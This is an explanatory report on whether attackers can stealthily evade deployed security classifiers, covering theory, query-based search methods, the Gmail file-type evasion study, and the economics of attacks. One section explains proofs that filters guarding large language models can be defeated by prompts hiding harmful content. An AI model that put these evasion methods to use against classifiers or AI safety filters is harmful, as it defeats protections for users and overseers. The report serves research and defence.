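# Can attackers quietly evade deployed security classifiers? Access, cost, detection and defence

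## What security classifiers do, and what counts as stealthy evasion

A security classifier is a model that labels a file, an email, a web page or a request as malicious or benign, so that a larger system can block it, let it through or hand it to a person. Email providers run these models on messages and attachments, antivirus companies run them on programs, and security firms run them on web pages to detect phishing, such as a fake bank login screen that steals passwords. Most of these models learn to separate malicious inputs from benign ones by training on examples whose labels engineers trust. In an evasion attack, an attacker such as a spammer or malware author alters a malicious input so that an already trained classifier labels it benign.

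Researchers have studied such attacks for two decades but still disagree about whether an attacker with access to a classifier can always evade it, and whether the attacker can do so unnoticed. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because "access", "unnoticed" and "always" each have several meanings.

### From a file to a verdict

A security classifier usually works on a list of numbers, called features, that software computes from a program or web page. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset of 3.2 million files for testing malware detectors, describes each Windows program by 2,568 numbers. These include the file's size, how random its bytes look, whether its digital signature is self-signed, which of 76 text patterns occur in it, and what warnings appear when software parses it. All of these are static features, which a scanner can compute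 without running the program. Dynamic features come from running the program in a sealed test environment, and include system calls, edits to files and network traffic (Park and Yener, 2020, *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers*). For spam, the simplest features are the words in the message.

A classifier's feature space consists of the numbers it computes. The problem space consists of the working programs, pages and messages that an attacker has to produce. A change that is easy to write down in the feature space may be hard to make in the problem space.

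The model combines the features into a single score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the features. A neural network's calculation is far more complicated but also produces a number. Some systems reserve a middle range of scores for uncertain cases. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examines a commercial phishing detector that runs several image classifiers over a page, including one for logos and another for input forms, and produces a "phishing confidence" score. The detector decides clear cases automatically and sends uncertain ones to human analysts, who received 9,174 of them in July 2022 out of hundreds of thousands of inputs.

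The classifier is also only one part of a deployed system, which includes other detectors, rules, logs, account controls and people. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes how Gmail scans attachments in stages, because running the most advanced detector on every one would be slow and expensive. Gmail first checks a file against signatures of known malware, then identifies its type, then passes it to a scanner that specialises in that type. Magika, a neural network that helps identify the type, doesn't judge whether a file is malicious, but its errors can send a malicious file to the wrong scanner.

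### Why the threshold cannot simply come down

Lowering a classifier's threshold can catch evasive files that score just below it, but it also risks flagging more benign files, which vastly outnumber malicious ones. Suppose a provider scans a billion files a day and one in 10,000 is malicious, for a total of 100,000. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% will wrongly flag one benign file in a thousand, or about a million that day. Even if it catches every malicious file, ten out of eleven alarms will be false.

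*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) treats ignoring this arithmetic, the base-rate fallacy, as a common error in research. In its milder example, with one malicious input per hundred benign ones, a detector that catches 99% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate still raises 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones. The share of false alarms depends on how rare attacks are, which varies by setting. *Machine Learning in Cyber-Security* (2018) calls imbalances of 1 to 10,000 common, whereas *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021) cites about 80 benign files to one malicious file on a network. At 80 to 1, most alarms in the billion-file example would be true, but the provider would still block nearly a million harmless files a day, because the number of false alarms hardly depends on how much malware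 there is.

Engineers therefore first choose a false-positive rate that customers will tolerate, such as 0.1%, and then adjust the threshold to meet it, as *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020) explains. As an example of the harm false positives can do, the paper describes a production detector for malicious macros (small programs inside office documents) that kept flagging 58 benign files through several versions of the model. Most of those files came from two commercial financial tools that many businesses use.

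The antivirus company Kaspersky is stricter still. It built a neural network similar to the one in its product and set the threshold for one false alarm per 100,000 benign files. At that setting, the network detected about 60% of the malware in the company's test collection. In the billion-file example, it would raise roughly 10,000 false alarms and miss 40,000 malicious files, even if no attacker tried to evade it. Other layers of the product are meant to catch what the network misses. Still, to evade such a model, an attacker has to get a file's score below a threshold that was deliberately set high.

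### What an evasion attack is

The standard formal definition goes back to Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*. They give the attacker a cost function a(x), which measures how much worse an altered input x is for the attacker than the ideal one, and a classifier c, with c(x) = 1 for malicious and c(x) = 0 for benign. The minimal adversarial cost is then

MAC(c, a) = the minimum of a(x) over all x with c(x) = 0.

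It is the lowest cost of any input that passes. For example, a linear filter might label any message scoring above 5 as spam, and a spam message might score 7. Deleting the product's name would lower the score by 2, but an advertisement that does not name the product is nearly worthless, so we assign this change a cost of 10. Adding an innocent word lowers the score by 1 and costs 1. The lowest-cost evasion is to add two innocent words, at a cost of 2.

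For security purposes, the definition must also require that the object remain malicious, which the spam example handles only through the costs it assigns to changes. A program that passes the scanner because it no longer runs does not count as evasion. The minimal evasion cost is therefore the lowest total cost of permitted changes that get a detected malicious input past the classifier while keeping its malicious function. Lowd and Meek also assume that the attacker can produce any combination of features, which they call an idealization, and this assumption often fails for programs.

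Two other kinds of attack can lead to the same wrong verdict. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself, so that the model learns the wrong thing. The US standards agency NIST (2025) separates poisoning, which happens during training, from evasion, which happens after deployment. An attacker may also break into the machine that hosts the classifier, or exploit an ordinary software bug to switch it off. NIST leaves such attacks to traditional cybersecurity. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* points out that if a scanner parses a file imprecisely, an attacker may be able to hide content from it. This could be classed as either evasion or a software exploit, but this report counts it as evasion as long as the attacker changes only the input.

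### How much the attacker can see

The difficulty of finding an evasion depends heavily on what the attacker learns about the classifier. Five situations cover most cases.

| Access | What the attacker has | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The model itself, so the attacker can compute how each change affects the score | A detector inside software on the user's machine; a published model |
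| Scores | A number for each submitted input, which shows whether a change helped | A 2021 phishing contest whose detectors returned a probability |
| Verdicts only | "Malicious" or "benign" for each submitted input | An upload filter that either posts or blocks an image |
| A substitute model | A home-made model trained on similar data; evasions found there may also work on the target | A target that runs on the security company's servers |
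| No feedback | Nothing, or a consequence that arrives late and without explanation | Large platforms with several hidden layers of defence |

The usual terms are less precise. "White-box" access means knowing the classifier's parameters, and "black-box" access means only being able to submit inputs and see the score or verdict, but definitions vary. NIST includes the training data in white-box knowledge. In *REPLICANT* (2026), a system for generating evasive malware, the white-box attacker has unrestricted access to the target and uses its scores and features, while the black-box attacker sees only verdicts and trains on a substitute. The black-box attacker in the Gmail study knows the architecture and training code and lacks only the defender's secrets. Two papers that report "black-box" success may therefore describe quite different attackers.

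An attacker with limited access to the target can compensate by using a substitute model. In a transfer attack, the attacker searches for an evasive input on the substitute, where every parameter is visible, and then tries it on the real target. Limited access is still a disadvantage. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that tools that generate evasive malware without knowledge of the model are typically slower and may succeed less often than tools that use such knowledge.

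Most experiments give the attacker at least a verdict, so the last row of the table is easy to forget. Apruzzese and colleagues report that a spammer blocked by Facebook typically cannot tell which layer of the defence was responsible, and that the same input may get different responses at different times. To learn the verdict of the phishing detector described above, an attacker would have to subscribe to the company's product, visit the phishing page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist.

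### Four meanings of stealth

An evasion can escape a person, a classifier, a monitor or a later investigator, and writers use "stealth" for more than one of these.

The oldest use of "stealthy" in this literature comes from image research, where a small change to the pixels can alter a model's verdict while the picture looks the same to a person. NIST uses the word in this sense when it describes altered inputs as often "stealthy and imperceptible to humans". This kind of stealth probably matters little to real attackers. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need an altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can visibly crop the picture, because the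 viewers also want the stream to escape detection.

Most experiments measure stealth towards the classifier, which means only that the final object passes, regardless of what happened during the search for it. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) instead defines stealth by the search itself. A query is an input the attacker submits to learn the classifier's response, and a flagged query is one the classifier labels malicious. An ordinary query has little consequence for the attacker, but a flagged one may lead to a suspended account. The paper therefore calls an attack stealthy if it minimises a weighted total of all queries, in which flagged queries count far more than the rest.

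Finally, stealth towards a classifier can be temporary, because a malicious file or message that passes at first may be detected later. Microsoft's *Zero-hour auto purge* finds and neutralises malicious messages already delivered to users' mailboxes. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on the scanning service VirusTotal detected at first. When the service scanned them again at least 30 days later, five or more unrelated products flagged each file. The dataset cannot show how many malicious files remain undetected, because it labels a file benign if no product detects it on the later scan. It also does not establish that anyone designed the 6,315 files to evade a particular model, since some may just have been new.

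The Gmail study illustrates the difference between these meanings for malware. By changing no more than 13 bytes per file, Nasr and colleagues got Magika to misidentify 90% of the files they tried in seven common formats. That figure is for the file-type model alone. As a proof of concept against the whole system, they got one malicious PDF, which popular antivirus scanners already missed, through Gmail to a second account of their own. Google has since deployed a hardened model.

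The search raised no alarm at Gmail because the researchers ran most of it on their own copy of Magika, which was public and had the same parameters as the production version. They sent Gmail only a few samples to confirm the match, and the final file passed. Whether a later investigation would have found it is unknown, since they had Gmail's permission in advance and disclosed the attack. The researchers argue that changes to a program must leave it working but need not be imperceptible to people, because nobody judges a program by looking at its bytes. A file with 1,000 altered bytes that still does its damage is as much malware as a file with ten. They count altered bytes to gauge difficulty and compare defences.

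Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to post a banned image on a social network whose filter returns only a verdict. The user submits many altered versions until one passes the filter and still looks just like the original. By the standards of image research this is a perfect result. But in every existing attack they measured, at least half of the queries were flagged, so the network may close the account before the search is over. They took those measurements on ordinary photographs, treating one category as if it were forbidden. If the image does go up, its close resemblance to the original becomes a drawback, because anyone who sees it can recognise the banned content and report it.

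### What "unavoidable" could mean

The question is whether an attacker with a specified level of access can always obtain a version of a detected malicious object that still works, passes the deployed system, and goes unnoticed by a specified observer. Someone who calls evasion "unavoidable" may be making any of four claims, each stronger than the one before.

The weakest claim is that an evasion exists, meaning that some permitted change would make the object pass. A stronger claim is that the attacker can find it. Lowd and Meek illustrate the difference with a classifier that labels exactly two inputs benign. If the attacker knows one of them but would prefer the other, a better evasion exists, but finding it takes a lucky guess or an exponentially long search. For linear classifiers with continuous features, by contrast, they prove that a manageable number of queries is enough to find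 a nearly optimal evasion. A still stronger claim is that the evasion is worth the effort, which depends on what the attack earns and what else the attacker could do with the same effort. The strongest claim is that the attacker can use the evasion unnoticed, in whichever of the four senses matters to that attacker. The word "always" also needs care, because a spammer who must deliver one particular message has a harder task than one who is happy to get any advertisement through.

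There are three main positions in the debate. Some argue that access makes evasion unavoidable, and they point to impossibility theorems and a long record of broken defences. Others, including Apruzzese and colleagues, argue that the effort required makes such attacks rare, because real attackers have simpler ways to get what they want. The third position is that defenders can detect the search for an evasion even where they cannot prevent the evasion itself. The positions rely on different meanings of "unavoidable", so all three could be right up to a point. They conflict directly when the attacker has a copy of the model, as in the Gmail case, and can therefore search with little effort and without the defender seeing.

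## The case that access makes evasion unavoidable

The claim that an attacker with access to a classifier can always evade it unnoticed rests on five premises:

1. Every useful classifier errs: it labels some malicious inputs benign.
2. Such errors lie close to most of the malicious inputs that the classifier detects, so a small change is enough to reach one.
3. Access to the classifier lets the attacker find that change.
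4. The changed object still does its harm.
5. Nobody notices, either during the search or afterwards.

The conclusion follows from the five premises, but they need different kinds of evidence. The first two together mean that an evasion exists, which is the weakest reading of "unavoidable", and the third adds that the attacker can find it. Mathematical theorems bear on both claims. The other two premises, that the altered object still works and that nobody notices, depend on programs, logs and people, so theorems about classifiers cannot settle them.

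### Why no detector is perfect

The oldest impossibility results concern computer viruses, programs that copy themselves into other programs. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, asked whether a procedure D could correctly decide whether any given program is a virus. Suppose D exists. An attacker can then write a program that runs D on itself, does nothing if D labels it a virus, and infects other programs if D labels it harmless. D is wrong either way, so no procedure can classify every program correctly.

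In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans reaches the same conclusion from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will finish. Given any program P, an analyst can redirect its file operations so that it cannot infect anything, then add an infection step at the end. The combined program behaves like a virus exactly when P finishes, so a perfect virus detector would solve the halting problem. Evans notes that similar arguments apply to almost any interesting program behaviour, so a broader definition of malware would not help.

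Running a program instead of reading it does not solve the detection problem either. Cohen gives the example of a compiler, which translates source code into working programs. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus by Cohen's definition, but it behaves like one only when it receives certain inputs. A behavioural detector would have to recognise those inputs in advance, which is the same detection problem.

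Cohen's argument constructs a different program for each detector to misclassify. David Chess and Steve White strengthened it in 2000 by describing a single virus that no detector identifies perfectly. *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024), a post on Juan Tapiador's blog 3OHA, explains how. The virus is a family of programs that rewrite part of themselves as they spread. For any detector, there is a program that contains the detector and spreads as a member of the family only if the detector classifies it as clean. Having a sample of the virus therefore does not guarantee a perfect detector for it.

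These theorems do not guarantee that an attacker can evade detection, because the unavoidable error may be a false alarm. When D labels Cohen's program a virus, the program does nothing, so D has flagged a harmless program. A detector can avoid every miss by flagging all programs that it cannot prove safe. Chess and White draw the practical lesson that even a defender who has a copy of a virus may be unable to build a detector for it that never raises a false alarm.

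The word "useful" in the first premise therefore matters. A provider that can tolerate only one false alarm per thousand or per hundred thousand benign files has to let some malicious files through. In 1984 Cohen suggested that defenders might accept this compromise, with some false alarms and some misses, to catch many viruses. Kaspersky's test network missed about 40% of malware at the threshold the company chose, so no theorem is needed to show that classifiers err in practice.

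Evans adds that the theorems assume unlimited memory, whereas real computers have finite memory. On a finite machine, a detector could in principle determine whether a program halts by simulating it until it finished or returned to an earlier state. This would take an astronomical number of steps, so the practical obstacle is time.

Undecidability thus supports a weak form of the existence reading, that every detector mislabels some program. This doesn't mean that a particular attacker's program has a similar version that would pass. Cohen's summary was that any given virus can be detected by some scheme and any given scheme can be evaded by some virus, so whoever moves last has the advantage. The proof also depends on a kind of access, because the contradictory program must be able to run the detector on itself.

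### Why many features help the attacker

How much an attacker must change each feature of a detected input to evade a classifier depends partly on how many features they can change. For example, suppose a linear classifier gives every feature a weight of 0.1, and a malicious input's score must fall by 5 to evade detection. An attacker who can change 1,000 features needs to move each by only 0.05, since 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 5. An attacker who can change only 10 features must move each by 5, which is impossible if the features run from 0 to 1.

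The total amount of change is 50 in both cases, however. Spreading it over many features helps only if many small changes are less of a problem for the attacker than a few large ones. They probably are for someone altering a picture, because a slight shift in every pixel is hard to see. A spammer who wants to alter as few words as possible would rather change 10 features than 1,000. If only the total change matters, the attacker gains nothing by spreading it and could change a single feature by 50, if its range allows.

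Many security features are yes/no facts, such as whether a word occurs in a message. The attacker cannot change such a feature by 0.05, only reverse it, which lowers the score by 0.1 in this example. Evasion then takes 50 reversals. With only 10 features, the score can fall by at most 1, so evasion is impossible. With 1,000, the attacker can look for the 50 reversals that do the least damage to the message. A long list of features therefore helps the attacker by providing more options, even though no single change becomes smaller.

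### How close the errors lie

The linear example covers one simple kind of model. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a theorem about every classifier, linear or not. They treat each input as a point on the unit sphere in n dimensions, which is the set of all points at distance 1 from a centre. The theorem makes three assumptions about a class c, which for present purposes is the class of malicious inputs:

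- The classifier assigns a label to every point on the sphere.
- The inputs in class c follow a probability density that never exceeds V times the density of an even spread. If they are spread evenly, V = 1.
- The classifier assigns label c to at most half of the sphere.

Now draw an input at random from class c. With probability at least

1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2),

either the classifier already mislabels the input, or a move of at most ε along the surface changes its label.

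The proof takes the region that the classifier does not label c, which covers at least half of the sphere, and adds every point within ε of it. The isoperimetric inequality, a classical result, guarantees that this enlarged region is at least as large as a half-sphere enlarged by the same distance. In high dimensions an enlarged half-sphere covers almost the whole sphere, because nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator. On an ordinary globe, extending the southern hemisphere by 0.1 radians, or about six degrees of latitude, adds only 5% of the surface. In 1,000 dimensions, the same extension brings the covered share to more than 99.5%. Safe inputs can lie only in the uncovered part, and the fraction of class c's inputs found there is at most V times the fraction of the sphere left uncovered.

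For n = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and evenly spread inputs, the formula gives at least 99.6%. A move of 0.1 is short, since two random points on such a sphere are typically about 1.57 apart. But the guarantee disappears once V exceeds about 236, because the formula then gives a negative number.

Shafahi and colleagues also prove versions of their result for features that run from 0 to 1. One version limits how many features the attacker can change, which suits security better than a limit on distance. If inputs were spread evenly over all possible values of the 2,568 features in the EMBER2024 malware dataset, changing 117 features would be enough to evade the classifier in at least 99% of cases. Real programs are far from evenly spread, so this figure only illustrates the formula.

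The theorem's other assumptions also matter for security. If a classifier labels most of the space malicious and passes only a small region of familiar inputs, the theorem applies to benign inputs instead of malicious ones. Most benign inputs would then be close to inputs labelled malicious, which is bad for users but doesn't help an attacker. An extreme example is a system that blocks every program not on an approved list.

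The theorem also doesn't cover a classifier that can answer "don't know", as Shafahi and colleagues point out, although attackers could still push inputs into that category. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, describes a 2020 defence that works this way. It searches for two rules that both fit the training data but disagree about the new input, and abstains if it finds such a pair. If one of the rules being considered gives the correct labels, an answer on which all the fitting rules agree must be right. A security team using this defence would be left with a queue of undecided cases, like the one the phishing company's analysts handle.

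Another gap is that Shafahi and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the label changes, even if the altered input no longer belongs to its original class. A malicious program that the alteration made harmless would count as a successful evasion if the classifier then labelled it harmless. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) separates this definition from a stricter one, under which the classifier's label for the altered input must be wrong. Its example is a rule that depends on whether the number of active features is odd or even. Changing one relevant feature changes the correct answer, so under the looser definition an attack can succeed on every input, even against a classifier that is never wrong.

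Gourdeau and colleagues cite an earlier result that uses the stricter definition. If inputs are spread evenly over all combinations of n yes/no features, an attacker who may change a number of features proportional to √n can raise a classifier's error rate from 1% to 50%. So when inputs are spread out this way, an attacker can reach even a small set of errors from a large share of inputs.

### Concentrated data and the existence of robust classifiers

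Real data are usually concentrated in a small part of the space of possible inputs. Photographs, for example, occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, because most random combinations of pixel values look like noise. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) shows that this kind of concentration determines whether a robust classifier can exist. A robust classifier is one that gives the right label to nearly all inputs, even after any change of size ε.

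They first prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated, meaning that nearly all of its inputs lie in a region that makes up at most a share exp(−nε) of the space carrying that class's label. With n = 1,000 features and ε = 0.1, this share is less than one part in 10^43.

Concentration alone does not ensure that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could concentrate in the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore also require each class to concentrate in its own region, with little overlap even after the regions are enlarged by twice the attacker's maximum move. A robust classifier then exists. In their example, one class sits in a small cap on the sphere and grows denser without limit towards the cap's centre, while the other is spread evenly over the rest. V is infinite for the first class, so Shafahi and colleagues' formula gives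 no guarantee. A flat cut along the edge of the cap still separates the two classes, and an attacker who can move an input by a tenth of the cap's radius succeeds against only about a tenth of the inputs inside it, whatever the number of dimensions.

The two theorems are compatible because one applies to fairly spread-out data and the other to concentrated data. Pal and colleagues think natural images are concentrated, because people recognise altered pictures well and researchers have built classifiers with proven but limited robustness to small changes. Neither paper measures the concentration of programs, emails or web pages. The condition that the classes stay apart looks especially doubtful for these, because malware authors and phishers have a strong incentive to make theirs resemble legitimate ones.

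Shafahi and colleagues' experiments also suggest that concentration matters more than the number of features. They enlarged pictures of handwritten digits to 3,136 pixels and compared them with small colour photographs of 3,072 numbers each. The classifiers for photographs were far easier to fool, even after training on altered examples, which the researchers attribute at least partly to the greater variety of the photographs. They also prove that enlarging a picture by repeating its pixels does not make it fundamentally easier to attack, because the change needed grows in step with the picture. Adding features therefore helps an attacker only if the new features can vary at least partly independently of the old ones.

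"Are adversarial examples inevitable?" calls its title question "ill-posed" because, although every classification problem has some limit on robustness, that limit depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and the measure of change. The paper adds that nobody can know the exact distribution of real images, but suggests that the limits for complex images are probably worse than intuition would indicate. For malware, the right measure of change is even less clear, because it must reflect how hard each change is for the attacker to make. The theorem thus supports the existence reading only for some kinds of data and some measures of change, where every classifier has errors close to most inputs.

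### When a robust classifier exists but nobody can find it

Even if a robust classifier exists, defenders can't use it unless they can find it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why known classifiers are easy to fool. There may be no robust classifier, finding one may take too many training examples, finding one may take too much computation even with enough examples, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet. They argue that the third reason, too much computation, deserves to be taken seriously.

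The evidence is an artificial task on which an ordinary learning algorithm quickly reaches high accuracy. A learner with unlimited time could find a robust classifier for this task from relatively few examples. But for any algorithm that works from averages over the data, as most standard training methods do, the number of steps needed to find one grows exponentially with the number of features.

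Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) give a simpler and stronger version in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*. One class consists of random strings and the other of strings from a generator with a secret key. Anyone with the key can separate the classes, even after large changes to the strings. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient learner without the key can do better than chance. The researchers then add a feature that reveals the label. An ordinary learner reads that feature and scores almost perfectly, until an attacker alters it slightly and leaves the learner with no usable information about the label. The researchers also note a case missing from their earlier list, in which a defender has a robust classifier that takes too long to run.

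Gourdeau and colleagues show that changing a single feature can be enough to defeat a learner when nothing is known about how the data are distributed. Suppose that two features always occur together in the training data, but only one of them determines whether a program is malicious. The learner cannot tell which. Either guess works perfectly on ordinary programs, but if the guess is wrong, an attacker can cause errors by changing just one of the two features. Whatever the learner does, in at least one of the two cases the attacker can cause errors on at least half of the inputs. Gourdeau and colleagues extend this argument to every non-trivial set of possible rules.

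Defenders can do better if the inputs are known to be evenly spread. For rules of the form "malicious if all of these features are present", robust learning is then possible against an attacker who can change a number of features proportional to log n. If the number the attacker can change grows faster than log n, a learner needs more examples than any fixed power of n.

These results also show only that evasions exist, but they apply to the classifiers a defender could realistically build. On some artificial tasks designed to be hard, every classifier that an efficient learner produces is open to some evasion, even though a better classifier exists. Nobody has shown that detecting malware or phishing is such a task. The results do weaken the argument that, because people recognise altered photographs, engineers must be able to build a machine that does too.

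### Finding the evasion with queries

Proving that an evasion exists does not show that an attacker with access can find it. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem covers all classifiers but gives no search method, and they acknowledge that finding an evasion may be too hard computationally even where one exists. Lowd and Meek give a search method, but only for linear classifiers.

Their attacker sees only verdicts and starts with two inputs, one that the classifier labels malicious and one that it labels benign. Since the benign one already passes, the difficulty is to find a passing input that is nearly as good for the attacker as the ideal one. For features that can take any value, the search has four steps:

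1. Change the malicious input into the benign one, a feature at a time, until the verdict flips. The last feature changed must have a weight other than zero.
2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving until the input lies just on the benign side of the threshold.
3. From there, measure how far each other feature has to move to flip the verdict. A feature with a large weight needs only a small move, so the distances reveal the relative weights.
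4. Return to the ideal malicious input and change only the feature that lowers the score most per unit of cost, until the input passes.

The result costs at most slightly more than the lowest possible cost of evasion, and the attacker can make the excess as small as desired by using more queries. The number of queries is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In a blind search through combinations, it would double with every added feature.

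Yes/no features are harder for an attacker, who cannot approach the threshold gradually. Lowd and Meek prove that determining whether a feature can affect the verdict is NP-complete, which means the problem has no known fast solution. An attacker can still get close to the best evasion without learning the weights. The attacker starts with a legitimate message and turns it into the ideal spam message word by word, keeping each change that still gets past the filter. The attacker then tries to replace two of the remaining differences with one. If all changes count equally, the final message needs at most twice as many changes as the best possible one.

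They tested this method on two linear spam filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by the recipients. The simulated attacker did not know the filters' roughly 290,000 features and worked from lists of ordinary English words. Depending on the filter and the list, the typical successful search ended with 10 to 34 changed words. More than half of these searches came within 17% of the lowest possible cost, and none exceeded it by more than 50%.

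The number of queries varied much more, with medians from 9,000 to 261,000 and a worst case of about 6.5 million. At one message per second, 261,000 queries would take three days and 6.5 million would take about 75 days. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the search could not start because swapping words in the message body did not change the verdict. Lowd and Meek expected that a real attacker would get around this by trying a different pair of messages, and that knowledge of spam would greatly reduce the number of queries.

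*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extends the theory to classifiers whose malicious or benign region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. An example is a detector that accepts all network traffic within a certain distance of a typical pattern. The attacker again needs only a polynomial number of queries to find an evasion that is nearly as close as possible to the intended attack, and does not need to reconstruct the whole boundary between the regions. The regions of a neural network need not be convex, so this guarantee does not generally cover the networks in modern detectors.

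For neural networks, the evidence is mainly empirical. An attacker who has the parameters can lower the score step by step, though success is not guaranteed. Shafahi and colleagues describe how such attacks defeated a series of defences for image classifiers, including a whole group presented at one conference in 2018. The attacks have a strong record against proposed defences, but this does not show that every defence must fail. The record also comes from images, whose pixels an attacker can adjust freely.

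Lowd and Meek's theorems give the best support for the claim that an attacker can find an evasion, and they apply to an attacker who sees only verdicts. They assume that the attacker can set the features freely and that the classifier answers consistently throughout the search. Lowd and Meek left open the cases where the answers are noisy or the provider keeps retraining the filter. They also count all queries equally, including those that the filter blocks and the provider could trace to the sender. An attacker with a copy of the model, as in the Gmail study, avoids both problems because the copy does not change and nobody is monitoring the queries.

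### Filters weaker than the system they guard

A classifier may also fail because it has much less computing power than the system it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that block user prompts that would lead a large language model to give harmful answers. Such a filter has to use much less computing power than the model, because if it were equally capable, the provider could use it in the model's place and would also have to ask whether the filter itself could be trusted.

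Ball and colleagues prove that, for some models, an attacker can quickly write harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can tell apart from innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that the sender can lock quickly but that take a long computation to open. The model has enough time to open the message, but the filter does not. They also prove that when a filter checks the model's answers, harmful answers can be indistinguishable from safe ones even if the filter has more computing power than the model.

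The attacker does not have to search here, so the theorem supports an especially strong form of the claim that an attacker can find an evasion. But it applies only to models that the researchers constructed for the proof, whose behaviour they call contrived. In their notes on a lecture by Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald explain that any honest model has a malicious replacement that defeats the filter, but that the theorem implies nothing about a fixed model that its developers trained honestly. An attacker who can replace the model has already done more than evade a classifier.

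Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. Their example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that seemed only theoretical before an attacker used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. This case is a good reason not to dismiss the theorem, but as a single example it cannot show how often such constructions lead to real attacks.

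Malware scanners are in a similar position, since an email provider can spend only a little time on each attachment, while a program may run for hours on the recipient's computer. However, the proof does not carry over directly, because in the theorem the model contains the procedure for opening the puzzle, which is why the prompt can look harmless. An ordinary computer has no such procedure built in, so a malicious program would have to include one, which a scanner could look for.

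## The case that attackers have cheaper options

An attacker who could find a way to evade a classifier may have no reason to look for one. Spammers, phishers and intruders want money or access, and fooling a classifier is only one way to get them. Apruzzese and colleagues, six researchers from two universities, Meta, Norton and the security firm Robust Intelligence, argue that attackers usually use simpler means. People from industry repeatedly said that "real attackers guess" at the 2022 seminar that led to the paper.

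*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* makes an economic argument. A gradient here is a calculation from the model's parameters of how each small change would affect the score. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that no defence is foolproof and that an attacker with enough resources will succeed. Security measures can only make attacks take more time and money or make failure more painful. A rational attacker then picks the method that works with the least time, money and risk. A rational defender weighs the price of a countermeasure against the likelihood of the attack and the damage it would do, and gives low priority to an attack that would succeed but that nobody is likely to try.

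### The knocked-over stop sign

Gilmer and colleagues made a similar argument in 2018. Many papers at the time warned that someone could subtly alter a stop sign so that a self-driving car would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the same person could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway. Another proposed attack was a licence plate that traffic cameras misread. A misreading might only send the photograph to a human reviewer, so a driver would do better to obscure the plate, which stops both the software and the reviewer from reading it.

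They found it implausible that malware authors would limit themselves to small changes in a detector's features. Sophisticated authors already encrypt the harmful part of a program and vary the code that decrypts it. Defenders often assume that a motivated attacker can fool statistical malware detectors, and deploy them where attackers have little incentive to try. An imperfect classifier can still be useful if it relies on features that are hard for attackers to change.

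An attacker's easiest option is to change nothing and hope that the classifier errs, which Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack". It would have worked for the roughly 40% of malware that Kaspersky's test network missed. A defence that protects against small alterations but causes more ordinary errors therefore helps attackers who change nothing. In a comparison of image classifiers that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, one hardened model was better than an ordinary one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

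In the same paper, co-author Ian Goodfellow disagrees with part of this. He argues that the number of errors a classifier makes matters less for security than whether attackers can find them easily and exploit them repeatedly. A criminal whose program is already detected gains nothing from the 40% that pass, and needs a dependable way to get that program past the classifier, which an evasion attack provides.

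### Why spammers cannot work slowly

Researchers often imagine a single classifier that reads a post and returns a verdict. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook's defence against spam differs from this picture. It has four layers:

- The automation layer looks for bots and scripts.
- The access layer looks for fake accounts, stolen accounts and stolen permissions.
- The activity layer looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting very fast.
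- The application layer examines the content itself, for example for nudity or hate speech.

Content classifiers, the usual subject of research papers, are the last layer of defence. An attacker who sends them a rapid series of test posts is likely to run into the automation layer first. The layers also share information, so an account that looks slightly suspicious may get a lower posting limit.

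This arrangement works because of how spammers earn money. Each spam post earns very little because few people buy fake sunglasses, so spammers have to post a lot, which makes them behave unlike ordinary users. A patient spammer who posted rarely and imitated ordinary users would be harder to catch, but would earn little for the effort. Apruzzese and colleagues expect such spammers to be rare and consider it acceptable for the activity layer to miss them. Their case study shows why beating one classifier is not enough, but they give no figures for how much spam each layer stops, so we can't tell how often attackers beat all four layers.

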